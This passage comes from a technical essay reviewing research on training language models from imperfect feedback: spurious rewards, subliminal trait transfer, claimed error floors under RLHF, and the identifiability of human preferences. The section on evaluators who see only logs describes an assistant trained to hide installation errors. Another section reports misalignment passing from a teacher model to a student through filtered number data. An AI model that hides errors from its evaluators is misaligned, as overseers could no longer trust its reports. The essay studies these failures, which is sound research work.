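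Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To keep training stable, clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of each word or word fragment. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A word with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but a word with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping therefore never stops words that are already very likely from becoming more likely, and random rewards can strengthen the model's existing habits.

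One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math models is to write solutions in the style of computer code without running it. Training with uninformative rewards increased the share of these solutions from 65% to over 90%. According to *Spurious Rewards*, the models tend to do better when they write this way, so strengthening the habit raised their scores without teaching them new skills.

Another possible reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the model had probably seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model did this for any problem in a newer set. On new arithmetic problems that the researchers generated, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

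Their own account of clipping suggests that this test is inconclusive. In the longer arithmetic problems, the next piece of text typically had a probability of about 0.5, and clipping has little effect at that level. A new task on which the model was already confident might have given a different result.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that a more accurate model benefits because it produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

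In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect depends on the model's earlier training. They took versions of OLMo 2 7B from different stages and trained each on newly generated arithmetic problems. Neither correct nor random rewards helped a version from early in pretraining much. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random ones by 4.3. After training on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Because the problems were new, memorized answers can't explain all of this gain.

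They also trained the last two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version improved more. When it had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points, while the earlier version gained 2.9. The number of wrong answers that received rewards was the same for both versions, so the explanation by Chen and colleagues can't account for the difference.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it indicated which of the model's abilities to use.

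These gains are unreliable. Across 12 versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Choosing the best run also requires knowing the correct answers.

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Their theorem also shows that training on these rewards would produce the same models with the same probabilities under any other definition of "correct", even one that treated a common arithmetic mistake as the right method. Such training strengthens or weakens whatever the model already tends to do, and accuracy improves only if those tendencies happen to favour the truth.

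### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also affect a model in ways that nobody reading the data would expect. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that didn't follow a strict format and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. This training raised the rate at which the copy named owls as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

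The trait generally passed only when the teacher and student were built on the same base model or on models with closely related starting points. The researchers also prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs now differ by approximately JΔ, where J describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

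This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The numbers look meaningless to a person, but they depend on the teacher's weights, so they carry some information about its trait. The student can use that information because of its own weights, much as the record of who received which form made it possible to decode the raters' answers. Random rewards contain no information to decode.

Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The prior knowledge that lets a model exceed its labels can therefore also make it absorb a trait that its developers tried to filter out, and checking the labels for accuracy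 would not reveal the problem.

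## Theorems that claim a permanent error floor under human feedback

Several papers claim to prove that a model trained on human feedback will keep making some errors however much data or computing power is added. Rodriguez Dominguez makes the broadest claim, that this error floor exists "whenever the human supervision channel is not sufficient" for the target, meaning whenever the labels leave some uncertainty about it.

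The main theorem uses two measures of a model. Its human risk is its average loss when the raters' labels count as correct, and its true risk is its average loss against the target. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem has three premises:

1. All information about the target comes through the human channel.
2. With enough data, training finds a model with the lowest possible human risk.
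3. Every model with the lowest human risk has a true risk at least γ above the best available, where γ is greater than zero.

The conclusion is that even with unlimited data, the trained model's true risk stays at least γ above the best available.

The proof has two steps. First, training ends at a model that fits the raters' feedback as well as possible. Second, every such model is worse than the best model by at least γ. The argument is valid, but the third premise is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the proof never uses the premise about information.

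Imperfect labels alone don't make the third premise true. Suppose raters of medical summaries are wrong 20% of the time at random. Each label leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, but the rule that agrees with the labels most often is still the correct one, so γ is zero and there is no floor. If the raters instead misjudge every summary that reports a relative risk, and those summaries make up a fifth of the total, the rule that best fits their labels is wrong 20% of the time and the theorem applies.

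Because the proof doesn't use the premise about information, the theorem also covers a learner that knows more than its raters. A pretrained model might recognize every mistake about relative risk, but it would still copy those mistakes if training made it fit the labels as closely as possible. This warning agrees with the experiments in which students became less accurate as they fitted their teachers' labels more closely. But the floor comes from the training objective, not from a lack of information. Developers can avoid it by correcting the labels, stopping early or giving weight to the model's own answers, because training then no longer minimizes human risk.

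Rodriguez Dominguez also derives the floor in six mathematical frameworks and presents the derivations as independent support. Two of them repeat the third premise in different notation, while the other four make separate claims. The operator-theory version assumes that the trained model converges to the raters' version of the task and that this differs from the true one. The version from PAC-Bayes theory, which studies how well learned models generalize, assumes that every model that best fits the raters has excess true risk.

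### A prediction made without the input

The information-theoretic version starts from the chain Y* → S → Θ and adds a step about accuracy. Writing R(D) for the number of bits that rate-distortion theory requires for an average error D, Rodriguez Dominguez concludes that

R(D) ≤ I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;S).

The first inequality would be correct if the model made its prediction from its weights alone. But the paper defines the target as a function of an input X, Y* = f*(X). As with the multiplication problems, the model receives the input before it answers, so the quantity in the middle should be I(Y*;Θ,X). This equals H(Y*), so the argument no longer gives an error floor.

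An extreme case shows how much the omission matters. Suppose a model has learned the correct rule from perfect labels, and someone gives it a new summary chosen at random. The weights alone contain no information about whether this particular summary is accurate, so I(Y*;Θ) is zero. The paper's inequality then implies that the model can only guess, but the model is always right because it reads the summary and applies the rule.

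One could repair the argument by treating the rule itself as the unknown target and counting the information in all the labels together. But that information can grow with the number of labels, as in the example where a few dozen labels were enough to pick one rule out of 1,000. The repaired argument therefore gives a permanent floor only if the labels can never supply the missing information.

The version from causal inference describes a case in which labels can't separate two possible answers, because raters give the same labels whichever answer is true. For example, raters might approve every summary of an article written in a language they can't read. This part of the argument is sound. But an error floor also requires assuming that **the right answers on the affected inputs are unrelated to everything the model has learned elsewhere**. A model that learned to check summaries of English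 articles may be able to check summaries of German ones too, even though the labels on the German ones are useless.

The version from category theory concerns two outputs that look the same to raters but deserve different scores. A predictor that receives only the raters' view must give both the same score, so at least one score is off by at least half the difference between the deserved scores. The argument is correct, but it doesn't cover a model with information the rater lacks, such as one that can read an original article the rater skipped.

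### When a biased rater still picks the best policy

In the game-theoretic version, RLHF maximizes U*(π) + B(π), where U*(π) is the true value of a policy π (a way of choosing outputs) and B(π) is the raters' bias in its favour. According to the theorem, the trained policy is always worse than the best policy unless the bias is the same for every policy.

This is false. Suppose one policy writes accurate summaries and has a true value of 1, and another writes flattering ones and has a true value of 0.6.

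| Raters' bias | Accurate policy's score | Flattering policy's score | True value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 in favour of the accurate policy | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 in favour of the flattering policy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 in favour of the flattering policy | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The bias differs between the policies in all three rows, but it does harm only in the last. A bias towards the policy that is already best doesn't change which policy is chosen, and neither does a bias too small to change the order. The proof derives an equality between the raters' favourite policy and the truly best one by relying on both being optimal, then wrongly extends it to every other policy.

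The same definitions do imply a weaker statement, that the loss can't exceed the bias in favour of the chosen policy minus the bias in favour of the best one. In the last row, that difference is 0.5. So if the bias is small for every policy training might find, the loss must be small too. Yudkowsky worries about policies for which the bias is enormous.

### Experiments that score below chance

Rodriguez Dominguez tests the theory by training three small reward models on human comparisons of chatbot replies. The models agreed with the human choice on 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of new pairs, where a coin toss would score 50%. Reversing the lowest-scoring model's answers would raise its score to 60.1%, so a shortage of information can't explain the result. With 300 test pairs, a score of 39.9% is very unlikely to be bad luck, and an error in the set-up seems more probable. The test also counted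 human choices as correct, so it could not measure how far those choices are from the truth.

More data generally improved accuracy. The largest model, RoBERTa-base, rose from 34.9% to 45.7% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 pairs. Rodriguez Dominguez reports that adding a second signal matched or beat human labels alone at every size, but at 8,000 pairs human labels alone did slightly better for all three models.

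That second signal was the probability that TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, assigned to each reply. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 5.9 percentage points in the main comparison. However, the paper elsewhere counts curated text as human supervision, and TinyLlama learned from text too. If a pretrained language model can count as an outside source of information, so can the pretrained model that the raters are training.

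In another experiment, the researcher chose the true reward function and could therefore measure errors directly. Giving the human signal more weight moved the learned scores further from the true ones. But the accuracy on pairs stayed between 49.3% and 51.3% for every mixture, so the errors remained even when the mixture contained no human signal.

One experiment used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect. Human-only scoring picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Adding an auxiliary signal with equal weight raised this to 98.3%, and using the auxiliary signal alone raised it to 100%. But that signal was 1 if the solution's answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the experiment shows only that scoring improves when the scorer is given the correct answers.

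On programming problems, the signal was whether the code passed its tests. That signal alone again scored 100%, while a reward model for style scored 48.1%. This signal, at least, is one developers can often get by running the code.

Rodriguez Dominguez correctly says that the limit applies only when people are the main source of information about the target, and that program execution, retrieval and other tools can lower the floor or remove it. The paper's weak point is its treatment of the model's own knowledge. Rodriguez Dominguez claims that signals generated by a model add no fundamentally new information, but the paper's formula has a term for what they add, and that term is positive whenever the model knows something about the target that the labels lack.

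### One message for each of 1,024 targets

Cao derives a floor from the general form of Fano's inequality. Suppose the target is one of M equally likely candidates and a guess based on the feedback is wrong with probability e. Then

h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(Y*|S).

The left side is the most uncertainty that can remain for someone who knows the guess. They may not know whether it is right, which accounts for up to h(e) bits. If it is wrong, they may not know which of the other M − 1 candidates is correct. Since h(e) is at most 1, and H(Y*|S) is log₂ M minus the information in the feedback, the inequality implies

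e ≥ 1 − (I(Y*;S) + 1) / log₂ M.

Cao multiplies this by the smallest loss that a wrong guess can cause.

Suppose an assistant writes medical summaries for patients, and each patient has ten yes/no preferences, such as whether to mention side effects first. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so specifying one takes 10 bits. If a patient's message carries 2 bits, the assistant gets the combination wrong with probability at least 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

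The error floor can be much higher than this. If the message has only four possible values, the assistant can make at most four different guesses, so it is right at most 4 times in 1,024. Fano's inequality gives a lower floor because it also covers other messages with the same average information, such as one that occasionally reveals everything and usually reveals nothing.

The mathematics is correct, but three premises limit where it applies. The first is that **every target is equally likely before the message arrives**. A pretrained model may have learned that patients who want one kind of detail usually want several others. If that knowledge leaves eight plausible combinations, and the message still carries 2 bits about which of them is right, the simplified bound falls to 1 − 3/3 = 0, though the full inequality still gives a minimum error of about 0.14. With four combinations left,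 2 bits are enough to identify the right one, so the error floor disappears.

The lower bound's second premise is that the target is independent of the public context, which the learner in Cao's model sees along with the message. A patient's earlier questions and the reason for the appointment would therefore have to reveal nothing about the ten preferences. Another part of the paper does include a term for what context reveals about the target.

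The third is that the learner gets only one message about each target. Five 2-bit messages could carry all 10 bits, for instance if each answers a different question about two of the preferences. If all five repeat the same answer, the error floor does not change.

The floor doesn't depend on the size of the dataset because, in Cao's model, each new label concerns a new target drawn independently of the others. The assistant therefore can't learn what this patient wants from a million messages from other patients, and since every combination is equally common, it can't even learn which combinations to expect. The bound holds even for an assistant that knows the whole distribution and makes the best possible guess.

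In ordinary RLHF, many labels concern the same target, such as a company's standard for an accurate summary, so information about it can accumulate. Cao's statement that more labels can't cross the bound is true when the target's complexity and the channel's capacity are both fixed, but it doesn't show that more labels about one shared standard are useless. The theorem sets a real limit in the situation it describes, where an assistant receives one short message from a stranger whose wishes it can't predict.

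The floor also depends on the loss function. If the assistant loses a tenth of a point for each preference it gets wrong, Cao's formula gives a floor of only 0.07, because two combinations may differ in just one preference. Rate-distortion theory gives a higher floor of about 0.24 for this loss. Neither figure means that 70% of the summaries will be useless to the patients.

Cao also rearranges the bound to calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. To choose wrongly at most 10% of the time, the assistant needs at least 8 bits for 1,024 equally likely combinations and about 17 bits for a million. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so a large increase in the variety of people's wishes requires only a modest increase in information.

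The paper also uses PAC-Bayes theory to derive an upper limit on the error, which depends on the same channel capacity. This limit is weak. At 2 bits per message, it guarantees only that the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.83, where the maximum loss is 1. More labels don't improve this, because the formula's allowance for the model's complexity grows as fast as the dataset.

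Cao acknowledges that developers would have to estimate the capacities and check the link between loss and candidates for each task. Measuring how much information feedback carries, and using the available questions where they matter most, is sensible practical advice.

### A gap that shrinks with every query

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is unreliable only in certain cases. A fraction α of cases are hard, and in these one of two actions is better. Which one depends on which of two possible worlds the learner is in. The learner may ask raters to compare the actions, and their answers on the hard cases differ slightly from one world to the other. They choose action 1 with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Let γ be the value lost by acting as though in the wrong world. After n queries, the expected loss in at least one of the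 worlds satisfies

loss ≥ (γ/4) exp(−nακ(ε)),

where κ(ε) is approximately 8ε² when ε is small.

This lower bound shrinks exponentially as the number of queries grows, so it isn't a permanent floor. If 10% of cases are hard and ε is 0.1, the bound falls from 11% of γ after 100 queries to less than 0.01% of γ after 1,000.

Gaikwad describes the result very differently in the abstract, as proof that any algorithm needs "exponentially many samples" to tell the worlds apart. The abstract gives this number as exp(nαε²), but n is already the number of samples. Solving the theorem for n gives a requirement proportional to 1/(αε²), multiplied by a logarithm that depends on the target loss.

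Gaikwad proposes to overcome the supposed exponential barrier with a "calibration oracle", a device that identifies the hard cases. The paper proves that a learner with this device needs at most

(1/(2αε²)) ln(γ/η)

queries to reduce the loss to η. This has the same dependence on α and ε as the lower bound for a learner without the device. In the example, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes at least about 400 queries without the oracle, and about 2,300 are enough with it. The two results don't contradict each other, but together they don't show that the oracle is necessary.

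Such a device could still save work, because the figure of 2,300 counts every case the learner draws, including the easy ones it throws away. If raters see only the cases the device flags, they need to label about 230. Gaikwad suggests flagging cases where two separately trained preference models disagree, or where a preference model predicts the answers badly. The paper also calculates how much the work increases when the device misses some hard cases.

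The definition of the feedback creates a further problem. In the latest version of the paper, the chance that a label favours the *truly better* action is ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the better action also changes from one world to the other. With ε = 0.1, the two changes cancel:

| World | Better action | Chance that raters choose the better action | Chance that raters choose action 1 |
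| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Action 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Second | Action 2 | 40% | 60% |

Read literally, the definition makes the labels identical in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the worlds. Any learner then loses at least γ/2 on average in one of them. This floor would be permanent, but it would come from a lack of identifiability rather than from a shortage of samples. The proof doesn't establish this floor, because it treats the labels as different in the two worlds.

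The oracle would not help under this reading, because it would show which cases are hard, but the labels on those cases would still be the same in both worlds. The learner would also need to know whether raters are usually right or usually wrong on them, which is a single bit. A few correct answers from specialists or prior knowledge about the raters could supply it.

An earlier version of the paper defines the feedback so that raters slightly favour the worse action in both worlds. The labels then differ between the worlds, and a learner that knows about this tendency can reverse them. A learner that trusts the raters will become more confident in the wrong action as it collects more labels.

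The calculation of how much feedback a learner needs still holds. If only 1% of cases are hard and raters' answers on them differ from an even split by 5 percentage points, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes at least 16,000 randomly chosen queries. Learning from rare cases with subtle errors takes many random queries, so it helps to find those cases before asking for labels.

### The price of inattention

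*Attention Limited Reward Learning* contains bounds that are better suited to human comparisons. The paper describes a rater's choice between two outputs by the formula

log-odds of choosing output 1 = η + βΔ.

Δ is how much better output 1 really is, β measures how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency to choose one output for other reasons, such as its length. When β is small, the information in a label about Δ is proportional to β², so halving a rater's attention cuts the information per label to about a quarter.

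Suppose there is no default, the outputs differ by one unit, and the learner knows β. To identify the better output with at most a 5% chance of error, the learner needs at least the following numbers of independent labels, according to the paper's bound.

| Attention, β | How often raters choose the better output | Labels needed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 |
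| 0.01 | 50.25% | 32,400 |
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough |

As with random label noise, the task becomes impossible only when the labels carry no information at all.

The paper also uses Fano's inequality. Like Cao, it assumes that the target is equally likely to be any of M candidates, which here are reward functions. But the target stays the same from one label to the next, so the information adds up. If each comparison can supply at most 0.01 bits about which of 1,024 reward functions is correct, the error probability after 200 comparisons is at least 0.7, the same bound as for Cao's single message. After 900 comparisons the lower bound is zero, so the result sets a minimum number of labels rather than a permanent error floor. The learner may still fail after 900 comparisons. A pretrained model that begins with fewer plausible reward functions would need fewer comparisons.

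A reward model can also make permanent mistakes even when the majority label is correct for every pair. In the paper's example, output A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters find B and C easy to compare but pay less attention to the other pairs. At one level of attention, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. But the standard RLHF reward model, which has to give each output a single score, ranks B above A when it learns from equal numbers of all three comparisons, and more labels only bring it closer to this wrong ranking. B's large margin over C pulls B's score up, while A's small margin over C holds A's score down.

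Counting the majorities would still rank A first. The error comes from a model that assumes equal attention, so better modelling can remove it without new information. If raters have no defaults, the comparisons reveal the correct order of each compared pair that raters pay some attention to, but not how large the differences are.

The paper looks for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to the log-odds for A over C. Among 32 models and 15,001 votes, 4.2% of the pattern violated this rule, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore doesn't fit the votes exactly. But the best such scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the evidence weakened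 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also came from many people with different prompts, so uneven attention is only one possible cause.

Defaults are a more serious obstacle than low attention. If the defaults are unrestricted, some set of them can make any reward function fit the comparisons perfectly. This permanent ambiguity affects only a learner that has nothing but the comparisons. The paper recommends collecting other evidence and helping raters notice the differences that matter.

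## Preferences that no amount of behaviour can reveal

If raters' default tendencies are unrestricted, their comparisons don't make the reward function identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. This fails when two targets, y and y′, give every possible set of feedback the same probability:

P(S|y) = P(S|y′) for every S.

By Bayes' rule, feedback S multiplies a learner's odds between two targets, y and y′, by P(S|y)/P(S|y′). Here that factor is always 1, so a learner that starts with odds of 3 to 1 still has those odds after a billion labels.

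Noise is a different problem, because enough labels can overcome independent errors as long as raters are right more than half the time.

Identifiability can also fail only partially. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two models of people's preferences predict the same answers to every comparison, no number of comparisons can distinguish them. It adds, however, that anonymous comparisons still reveal the overall direction of preference.

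Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate an earlier result about an evaluator who sees everything an AI system did and chooses by the logistic formula used in RLHF. Unlimited comparisons by this evaluator determine the value of every course of events, except for a constant added to all of them. This ambiguity is harmless because the constant never changes which course of events is best.

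### Wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that does matter. They give the learner the best data it could have, which is complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. They call this the person's policy, π, and treat it as the joint product of two things. The reward function R describes what the person wants, and the planner p turns wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes:

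p(R) = π.

The learner knows π and has to work out R. If a patient takes a painkiller every morning and skips it every evening, for example, at least four explanations fit that behaviour.

| What the patient wants | How the patient plans |
| --- | --- |
| Relief by day and a clear head at night | Always chooses the best action |
| The exact opposite | Always chooses the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |
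| Relief by day and night | Chooses well but forgets in the evening |

The first two patients act alike because the worst action under −R is the best action under R. The difference between the first and last patients matters to a doctor because a reminder would help one and annoy the other.

Any reward function R fits any behaviour π, because there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the consequence is serious. An AI system that knows nothing about the planner learns nothing about the reward from behaviour, so whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. For example, suppose it has to choose between two treatments, each worth between −1 and 1. The most it can lose is 2. If it always picks the same treatment, it may lose the full 2, and if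 it tosses a coin, it may still lose 1 on average.

Exactly opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour even when the planners are plausible. In the paper's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that she will lose. In both explanations, Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs.

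This problem has the same structure as the company's two rating forms, where "1" meant accurate on half of the forms and inaccurate on the rest. Behaviour corresponds to the file of answers, and the planner to the version of the form. The result therefore depends on a premise like the original argument's, that **nothing the learner knows favours one planner over another**.

### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

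Learners escape the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction by preferring simple rules, so one might hope that the simplest combination of planner and reward is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can produce π by applying p to R. So no such pair can be much simpler than π.
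2. A few extra lines turn a program for π into a program for a useless pair, such as a planner that always produces π together with a reward of zero for everything.
3. Useless pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable contains much more information, so it is probably more complex.

They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. They conjecture the fourth, mainly because a reasonable pair has to specify how much each bias affects each decision. With anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, like the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the pair would have to specify that difference too.

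This argument is weaker than it looks. A person's behaviour, π, already includes the effects of anchoring on chocolate and wine, so any program for π has to produce them too. If brains generate behaviour from something like wants and plans, the shortest program for π might contain both, but someone would still have to decide which parts of it count as wants.

Their better argument is that negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. They conclude that simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward function from its negative.

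"Can't distinguish" is a little too strong. A common way to prefer simple explanations is to halve the prior probability for each additional bit, so an explanation that is 20 bits shorter starts out about a million times as likely. A difference that the theorem treats as negligible could therefore determine which pair is favoured. But that pair need not be the right one, because the difference may depend on something as arbitrary as whether the programming language has a shorter name for pain or for comfort.

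### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about planners or rewards that observation can't supply. One example is the assumption that people who say they regret a decision usually mean it.

Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* uses anchoring to show how such assumptions work. Suppose people offer more for a product after hearing a high number that has nothing to do with it. Nearly everyone would call this a bias. But if they offer more because the seller complimented them instead of insulting them, and the whole exchange will be broadcast, Armstrong calls that perfectly rational. Something other than the product changed the offer in both cases. We judge them differently because we think people care about how others treat them in public, and don't think they care about random numbers.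 A model could predict every offer correctly without including any assumption about which of these things people care about.

It is less clear how many assumptions a learner needs. In the comments on Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, one reader describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The reader says this one choice is enough to reject the idea that they are perfectly anti-rational. This follows if one assumes that people usually act roughly in line with what they want. Armstrong agrees that such assumptions quickly eliminate the extreme cases, but replies that a vast number of wrong reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Neither calculates how much damage those remaining functions would do.

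### Evaluators who see only the log

This kind of ambiguity can arise even when the learner has an exact model of how the evaluator thinks. Lang and colleagues consider an assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can switch off error messages during the installation. If the evaluator rarely suspects hidden errors when the log shows none, ordinary RLHF trains the assistant to hide them.

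One remedy is to model what the evaluator believed, as Lang and Forré later proposed in more detail. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on. The evaluator's feedback therefore depends only on the average of the values they assign to the two cases, weighted by how likely they think each case is. If they think the cases are equally likely and rate the log at 5, we can infer only that the two values average 5.

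| Value of success with messages on | Value of success with messages off | Rating of the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | 5 |

All three rows fit the feedback perfectly. A learner that settled on the last row could have a strong incentive to hide errors, even if its model of the evaluator were correct.

Missing information does more harm here than noise. The paper shows that if evaluators see a noisy version of everything that happened, unlimited comparisons can still determine the values, provided the evaluators reason correctly about the noise and the noise never makes two different situations look statistically the same.

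Assumptions about the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity. In a second example, the assistant chooses between a short log and a long one. The paper assumes that the value of a whole run is the sum of the values of its moments. Here, every alternative reward that fits the feedback violates this assumption, so the feedback determines the values.

In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew what the evaluator believed found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback didn't determine the best policy, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. A learner can therefore be right about something its data don't determine.

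### Averages over people who disagree

The ambiguity can also come from pooling different people's preferences. A company that wants one model for all its users might aim for the highest average satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a learner can't use anonymous comparisons to work out which output has the highest average, even if every individual follows the standard formula.

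The first row below applies one of their examples to two medical summaries, the second of which offends a small minority. The second row shows a population without such a minority. Preferences are in log-odds, so a person who prefers summary 2 by 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time.

| Population | Choices of summary 2 | Average preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% prefer summary 2 by 0.5 and 10% prefer summary 1 by 10.5 | 56% | Summary 1 by 0.6 |
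| Everyone prefers summary 2 by 0.24 | 56% | Summary 2 by 0.24 |

Someone who strongly dislikes a summary can vote against it only once, so the comparisons don't record how strong the dislike is. One proof shows how far this can go. Suppose everyone prefers summary 1 by one unit. Now suppose instead that 1% prefer it by 100 units and 99% are indifferent. The average preference is still one unit, but summary 1 now wins only 50.5% of the comparisons. For any population, making the interested group smaller and its preferences stronger can bring the win rate as close to 50% as one likes without changing the average preference.

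Standard methods instead learn roughly how often each output beats the alternatives people saw it with. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that for 20% of the questions, the ranking of the answers could change with the choice of alternatives.

Asking the same person more than once can distinguish the two populations. If people compare the two summaries twice, their answers will match 58% of the time in the first population and 51% in the second. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many repetitions it takes to rank AI models by average preference. If Δ is the smallest difference between two models' averages, the number of repetitions per person and task has to grow only in proportion to log(1/Δ), and no method can make it grow more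 slowly. Averaging the usual estimates for each person can require about 1/Δ² repetitions, because those estimates are biased.

This result itself assumes that **a person's repeated answers are independent once their preference is known**, but people remember what they said. If everyone repeats their first answer, the answers match 100% of the time in both populations, so repeating the question adds no information. Developers also rarely have repeated answers from the same person. According to Aiyer and Shao, one large public collection contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

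The method also assumes that the same formula connects preferences to choices for everyone. It therefore treats a person who answers consistently as having strong preferences, though they may only be more careful than others. So even repeated comparisons do not fully resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward.

The practical loss can be modest. Shirali and colleagues simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length replies and trained reward models on their choices. The reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs when trained on anonymous comparisons, and on 93.9% when trained on labels chosen so that all three kinds of user agreed. The impossibility theorem covers every possible population, and the simulated population was an easier case.

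### Whether pretraining supplies the missing assumptions

A language model's pretraining data includes an enormous amount of text about what people want and the mistakes they make. For example, patients write that they keep forgetting their evening pill, and psychologists describe anchoring as a bias. A model could plausibly learn from such text which actions reflect a person's aims and which are mistakes.

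Armstrong objects that writing is behaviour too. A patient who writes "I keep forgetting" may have forgotten the pill, or may dislike it and want an excuse. In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong said that "unsupervised learning can never get the preferences of an agent". On this view, the psychology literature is "basically just text" until the learner has enough assumptions to interpret it. Having people label which statements are lies or biases does not help, because the labels are also human answers that need interpreting.

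This is correct as a claim about proof, because if two explanations give the whole corpus the same probability, reading the corpus can't change the odds between them. But a learner doesn't start with equal odds for every explanation. If its prior favours the ordinary interpretation of the patient's remark over the perverse one by 1,000 to 1, it will still favour it by the same odds after reading everything, so it will act on the right interpretation without having proved it.

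People seem to do the same. Armstrong's *Is my result wrong?* observes that people routinely work out what others want, and that those others often agree with the result. He attributes this to evolution giving people similar ways of interpreting behaviour, including their own. He concludes that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions, and that the ones humans share are enough.

Pretraining can help a model learn those shared assumptions. To predict text well, a model has to learn what most people would *say* a patient wants, even though what the patient really wants may not be identifiable from text. The learner then needs only one further assumption, that people's ordinary interpretations are usually right, which is much easier to supply than a list of every human bias. In the earlier terms of teaching and pointing, pretraining teaches the model how people interpret one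 another, and the assumption points to those interpretations. Armstrong hoped for something similar in the 2020 talk, guessing that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest and the other 98% easy.

The experiments without human labels offer some indirect support, since Llama models could predict which reply most people judged better. But those experiments couldn't show whether a model would recognize a mistake that most people make. The models that sorted political statements by leaning show that a prior can also favour the wrong reading.

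A wrong prior is also harder to correct when we infer preferences than in ordinary prediction. Past data can't prove that tomorrow's sky will be blue, but we can check the prediction tomorrow. If a model predicts a patient's behaviour perfectly but is wrong about what the patient wants, no later behaviour will reveal the error. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals.

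### When the learner can change the behaviour

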